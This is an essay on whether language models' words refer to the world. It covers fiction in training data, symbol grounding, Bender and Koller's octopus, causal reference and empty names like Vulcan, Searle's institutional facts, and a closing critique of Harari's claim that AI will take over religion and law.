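Most of the fiction that models are trained on has nothing to do with AI. In *Generative AI & Fictionality*, Roland and So (2026) cite an analysis of some 170,000 books used to train Meta's LLaMA, which found that about a third were fiction. To find out what novels add, they compared two versions of BERT, Google's 2018 language model, which fills in hidden words using the text on both sides. One version was trained on Wikipedia alone, the other on Wikipedia and about 7,000 novels. This comparison is useful because a model trained only on novels would also have to learn English from them, making the effects of fiction hard to separate from those of grammar.

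Roland and So conclude that novels strongly affect how a model generates characters, mainly by enabling it to produce plausible people who do not exist. They draw on the literary scholar Catherine Gallagher, who argues that a name in a realistic novel refers to nobody in particular but still suggests a region, a class or a family history. A reader can learn about such people from the novel without believing that the character ever lived.

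If the same is true of chatbots, novels may have helped make the Assistant possible, since it is also a plausible speaker who is nobody in particular. This is an inference from BERT to chatbots, because BERT has no Assistant and holds no conversations. Fiction could influence who seems to be speaking in this way without the model mistaking any novel for fact.

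## Is reasoning learned from human text grounded in the world?

A network trained only on text has never seen anything, so some philosophers and linguists conclude that its words are not about anything, whether it learned them from a novel or an astronomy textbook. A person who reads novels also learns many names that refer to nobody, but she knows other names for things she has seen. If these philosophers and linguists are right, the network cannot mistake a myth for a fact, because nothing it writes is a claim about the world.

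### The dictionary and the octopus

Stevan Harnad described the difficulty in 1990 in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*. He compared it to learning Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. A learner who knows no Chinese looks up the word for "horse" and finds more Chinese words, whose entries lead to others. The argument is roughly this:

1. A program that processes symbols handles them only by their shapes.
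2. Whatever it looks up about a symbol consists of further symbols.
3. Nothing in the program therefore connects a symbol to a thing, and the symbols have meaning only for the people who interpret them.

Harnad's solution was to tie some symbols to the senses and build other symbols from them. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes, for example, can learn what a zebra is from the words "a horse with stripes".

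Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, raise a similar problem for language models. They imagine two English speakers stranded on separate islands who send each other telegraph messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and cannot see the islands, but it learns to predict one islander's replies. It then cuts the cable and starts answering in that islander's place.

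Small talk goes well. When the other islander describes a coconut catapult she has invented, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!", because that was the usual answer to similar messages. Then a bear chases her, and she asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus is no help, because it has no idea what bears and sticks are. Bender and Koller's argument has four steps:

1. Meaning is a relation between words and what people use them to communicate, which concerns things outside language.
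2. Training on text alone supplies only the words.
3. The words alone do not contain enough information to work out the relation.
4. A system trained only on text therefore cannot learn meaning.

Bender and Koller gave the bear problem to GPT-2, a 2019 model, which answered "You're not going to get away with this!" Today's chatbots give sensible advice. Bender and Koller expected that a system without meaning would eventually give replies that revealed the lack. The chatbots' success therefore weakens the case for the third premise, but doesn't refute it, since the islander might be reading meaning into the reply, as she did with the catapult.

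The argument also covers fewer systems than it once did. Bender and Koller accept that a system might learn some meaning from text paired with photographs, or from programs paired with tests of what they should output. Many current models have trained on data of this kind.

### Structure in words and in the world

Text is less cut off from the world than the dictionary example suggests, because people write about a world that has a structure. Red is more like orange than like green, for example, and people tend to use the words for these colours in ways that reflect this. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes an experiment in which Patel and Pavlick showed GPT-3 the computer codes for some colours, such as (255, 0, 0) for red. The model could then produce codes for other colours fairly well. Li and colleagues found that the internal representations of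 12 models trained only on text could be mapped onto those of 14 models trained only on images.

Text therefore contains a lot of information about how things are related. But a matching structure doesn't determine which things the words are about. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) gives the example of a device that outputs 1 only if both of its inputs are 1. This pattern fits the word "and", since "A and B" is true only if both parts are true, but it fits equally well with two switches that must both be on. Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that such matches are too easy to find, so something else has to pick out the right one. In the colour experiment, the researchers' examples picked out the right match.

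Some words may have meaning without referring to any particular thing. Millière and Buckner report an argument by Piantadosi and Hill that "justice" and "perpetual motion machine" have no clear referents and get their meaning from their relations to other concepts. This account is more plausible for "justice" than for "horse". Even "perpetual motion machine" depends on "motion" and "machine", which apply to things in the world.

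### Words with a history

Another reply is that the words in the training text already refer to things, and a model's words can inherit this. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) imagine that some ants happen to trace "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" in the sand, and that a logic student called Luke texts the same sentence. Luke has read only one line about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, which wrongly credited him with Kurt Gödel's proof. Luke has still said something about Peano, even though his only information fits Gödel, while the ants have said nothing about anyone.

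The difference is that Luke got the name from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano. Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed this causal account of reference, in which people introduce a name for something and others learn it and pass it on, often knowing little about the thing itself. Someone who cannot tell an elm from a beech can still use "elm" to refer to elms, partly because she defers to experts.

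If a language model belongs to such a community, its word "Peano" refers to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen think this is plausible but do not claim to have proved it. The main obstacle is Kripke's requirement that anyone who picks up a name intend to use it for the same thing as the person they got it from. Someone who hears of Napoleon and gives the name to her pet aardvark is no longer referring to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the intention can be very slight, since small children have it, and they leave open whether models do. Millière and Buckner describe two ways around the requirement. Koch argues that a model's design takes the place of the intention, because it makes the model continue past usage. Pepp argues that mechanical repetition can pass on reference without any intention.

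Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that ambiguous words, like names, need a speaker's intention to settle what they mean. Suppose someone sees a shape in a window, takes it for an animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window." If the shape is a cricket bat, she has said something false because she meant the animal, even if everyone else thought she meant the cricket bat. They argue that a model has no such intention, so "bat" in its sentence would mean neither the animal nor the cricket bat. They add that a model has only one numerical code for the name "Muhammad", whichever Muhammad the text is about.

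A word starts with the same numbers in every sentence, but the network then revises them to fit the context. "Bat" can therefore end up with different numbers in a sentence about caves and a sentence about cricket. It is debatable whether this difference can replace an intention, but it gives the network a way to tell the two meanings apart.

Even if Mandelkern and Linzen are right, their conclusion covers only a model's words. They leave aside whether the model itself refers to anything. For example, the word "Peano" in a library book refers to Peano even though the book has no beliefs about him.

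### Training that ties internal states to facts

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a model's internal states can be about the world too. Such a state must carry information about something and have acquired the function of doing so. That function makes error possible. For example, a brain cell that evolved to detect edges misrepresents the scene if it fires when there is no edge. Smoke carries information about fire but can't misrepresent it, because smoke has no such function.

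A model gets its information about the world through the people who wrote its training text. Coelho Mollo and Millière do not think this stops it from being grounded, because most people also know about enriched uranium only through others. Like Hofweber and colleagues, they turn to post-training that rewards truthful answers to explain how a model's internal states could have the function of representing the world. Both accounts have the weakness that raters can be wrong.

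*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what this kind of grounding achieves if it isn't evidence that a model understands language. Coelho Mollo and Millière make no claim about understanding, and the cells that detect edges do not understand them. The grounding still matters for belief, because a belief about the world must be able to be wrong.

### Pictures and bodies

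Many current models take in images, and some control robots. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that neither ability is necessary or sufficient for grounding. They imagine a device that records everything its wearer sees, hears and does. A network trained on millions of people's recordings would connect the word "apple" with how apples look and the movements of picking one. But like a language model, it would only have learned to continue what other people had produced.

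In SayCan, a language model breaks a request such as "bring me an apple" into steps for a robot. The robot handles real apples, but nobody trained the language model on whether the robot succeeded. Hill and colleagues, by contrast, trained an agent in a virtual room to connect invented names, such as "dax", with unfamiliar objects by rewarding it for picking up the object named.

The argument is convincing about robot bodies but less convincing about pictures, because a photograph of an apple normally depends on an apple having been there, as Hofweber and colleagues' camera example suggests. But learning from its own successes and failures seems to connect a system to the world more strongly than an extra source of data does. Coding agents trained on whether their programs work have this kind of connection, though to programs rather than to physical objects such as apples.

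### Names for things that never existed

In 1859, the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier proposed that an unknown planet close to the Sun was disturbing Mercury's orbit. Astronomers called it Vulcan and searched for it for decades, but there was no such planet. Einstein's general theory of relativity explained Mercury's orbit in 1915.

On a causal account, the history of the name "Vulcan" leads back through textbooks to Le Verrier's calculations, and the history of "Zeus" leads back to worshippers and storytellers. Neither history reaches an actual planet or god. The philosopher Keith Donnellan argued that a name with such a history has no referent, which is why "Vulcan does not exist" is true. Kripke proposed that the names of fictional characters can refer to abstract things that storytelling creates. If this applies to myths, "Zeus is a figure in Greek myth" is about one of these abstract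 things rather than a god.

A model is not obviously worse placed with names like "Vulcan" than a person who knows them only from texts. Somebody at the start of the chain for "Peano" met the man, but nobody ever observed Vulcan, so the model lacks no contact that other speakers had. A speaker also cannot tell from her own use of a name whether it refers to anything. Le Verrier predicted the position of Neptune, which other astronomers then found. He was just as sincere about Vulcan, but that planet does not exist.

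People can more easily find out that a name refers to nothing. An astronomer could look for the planet Vulcan near the Sun during an eclipse and see that it isn't there. A model that has only text depends on someone reporting the failed search. If its training text ended in 1870, it might still treat Vulcan as a likely planet, but so might a person who knew astronomy only from the same texts. A model that can search current observations depends less on old texts.

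"Vulcan" is also the name of the Roman god of fire and of Mr Spock's home planet in *Star Trek*. If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right that only an intention can settle which one a speaker means, a model is at a disadvantage compared with a person because it lacks intentions. That problem would affect an ordinary ambiguous word like "bat" just as much as "Vulcan".

### Facts that people make by accepting them

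Money depends on people's attitudes in a way that planets do not. The philosopher John Searle analyses institutional facts with the formula "X counts as Y in context C". For a ten-euro note, this gives:

- **X:** a piece of printed paper issued by a central bank
- **Y:** ten euros, which can settle a debt
- **C:** the euro area, under its current laws

The note has this status because people accept the rule, which also covers notes that nobody has thought about. In one of Searle's examples, a note falls through a crack in the floor of the printing works and is never seen again, but it is still money. A perfect forgery isn't money, even if every shop takes it. So everyone can be wrong about a particular note, but they can't all be wrong about whether notes of that kind are money.

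Institutional facts also build on one another. Handing over the note counts as paying the rent, and paying the rent counts as keeping to the lease.

In *Sapiens*, the historian Yuval Noah Harari argues that strangers can cooperate in very large numbers because they believe in the same fictions, among which he counts gods, nations, money and companies. The obvious objection is that this treats conventions as falsehoods. Euro notes are money because everyone accepts them as money, but Mount Olympus would still have no god on it if everyone believed in Zeus.

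Harari partly answers this by saying that these shared fictions are not lies and have real effects as long as people believe in them. His view of money is close to Searle's, and the disagreement is mostly about the word "fiction". But calling money a fiction suggests that people who realize it depends on shared belief have found an error, when they have only understood how money works.

False stories and real conventions often occur together. A king's subjects may obey him because they think a god chose him, and his authority is then real whether or not the story is true. In Indian law, a Hindu deity can own the land its temple stands on. An atheist lawyer can agree that the deity owns the land without believing that the deity exists.

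We could test whether a model distinguishes these things by asking it what would change if people stopped believing. If nobody accepted euros, the notes would no longer work as money. If nobody believed that the Earth orbits the Sun, it would still do so. If nobody had ever believed in Zeus, there would be no temples to him, but there would still be no god on Olympus.

### Is a model closer to law than to apples?

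A description of an apple isn't an apple, but the wording of a statute is part of the law. This suggests that text may give a model unusually direct access to some institutional facts:

1. Laws, contracts and the rules of games consist partly of words that people have written or agreed to.
2. The training text contains many of those same words.
3. A model trained on it therefore has part of the fact itself, as well as descriptions of it.

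Coelho Mollo and Millière tentatively suggest that Othello-GPT may have acquired the function of predicting legal moves, since the rules of Othello determine which moves are legal. Its internal states could then be about the game.

Law is less self-contained. A bill that a parliament rejected can have the same wording as one that it passed, and a repealed statute reads the same as when it was in force. The difference lies in how the legislature voted and what courts and officials now accept. A model can learn these facts only from reports, as it does with apples, and the reports may be out of date.

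A sceptic can also argue that a model is outside these institutions altogether:

1. A convention exists because the people who take part in it accept it.
2. Accepting it involves commitments. A shopkeeper who takes a note gives up her goods for it, and a tenant who signs a lease can be sued.
3. A model owns nothing, and no court can hold it to a promise.
4. A model can therefore describe the convention but cannot accept it.

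Hattiangadi and Schoubye's view of language gives this some support. They think a speaker's intentions must respect the conventions of her audience. In Toronto, she cannot use "boot" to mean the trunk of a car, because she has no reason to expect Canadians to understand. A chatbot might choose the right word for a Canadian user, but on their view it would not intend to be understood.

Even if models do not help to keep money or law in existence, as the sceptic argues, it doesn't follow that they can't know about them. A historian can be an expert on Roman debt law without being subject to it. Taking part in a transaction also doesn't require accepting the convention behind it. If an AI agent pays a supplier from its owner's account, the payment is real and the owner bears the cost. Vending machines have long made sales without accepting any convention in Searle's sense.

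### Could an AI take over a religion, or start one?

Harari called language the operating system of civilisation in an essay for *The Economist*, *Yuval Noah Harari argues that AI has hacked the operating system*. He later predicted, at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 20 January 2026, that AI would take over whatever is made of words, including law and books. The Christian Post's *Historian Yuval Harari warns AI will take over religion, law and jobs* (2026) quotes him: "If religion is built from words, then AI will take over religion." His main example was Judaism, which he said gives final authority to the words in its books. He argued that no person can remember every word of every Jewish book but an AI easily can, so the greatest expert on the holy book may soon be a machine.

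Law and religion are only partly made of words, and expertise in the words doesn't confer authority. A country's best constitutional scholar doesn't become a judge by knowing the law. A judge's ruling is binding because people accept that she holds the office, and a database of every past case cannot issue a binding ruling. Religions have rites and communities as well as books, and their members have views about who may lead them.

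Harari could still turn out to be right if people came to accept machines as judges and priests. The machines would then hold those positions because people accepted them, however good they were with words. This reading fits Harari's advice that governments decide soon whether to recognise AIs as legal persons. Boston Global Forum's *Yuval Noah Harari at WEF Davos 2026* (2026) points out that such recognition could shift accountability away from people.

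Harari also asked what would happen if AIs with legal personhood created a religion that attracted millions of people. He did not think this far-fetched, because almost all religions have claimed a non-human origin. Chatbots can already write scripture on request and invent a god to go with it. Millière and Buckner describe a puzzle about naming. If a model's words refer to things only because of how humans have used those words in writing, it is unclear how the model can name something new, such as part of a picture it has drawn with typed characters. An invented god avoids this puzzle because its name, like "Vulcan", need not refer to anything. But people have to retell a text for it to become a myth, and live by it for it to become the basis of a religion.

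An AI that wrote a religion would not have to believe any of it, or even mean anything by it. Mandelkern and Linzen mention that people can read an omen into the flight of an eagle, although the eagle isn't telling them anything. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think a model's sentences are meaningless, yet they accept that people can acquire true beliefs from them. People could presumably acquire a faith from them too. The followers would supply the meaning, as the islander did for the octopus's messages, so even a successful AI-made religion would be little evidence that an AI believed in it.

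It would be more surprising if the followers were AI agents, though much would depend on how far people had prompted them. An agent whose owner has told it to found a church is following an instruction. Even agents that started exchanging prophecies unprompted might only be continuing a familiar kind of story, since their training text is full of prophets and sects. We would have better evidence that they accepted the religion if they kept its rules during unrelated work, after its scripture was no longer in their prompts, and when breaking a rule would have helped them finish the job.
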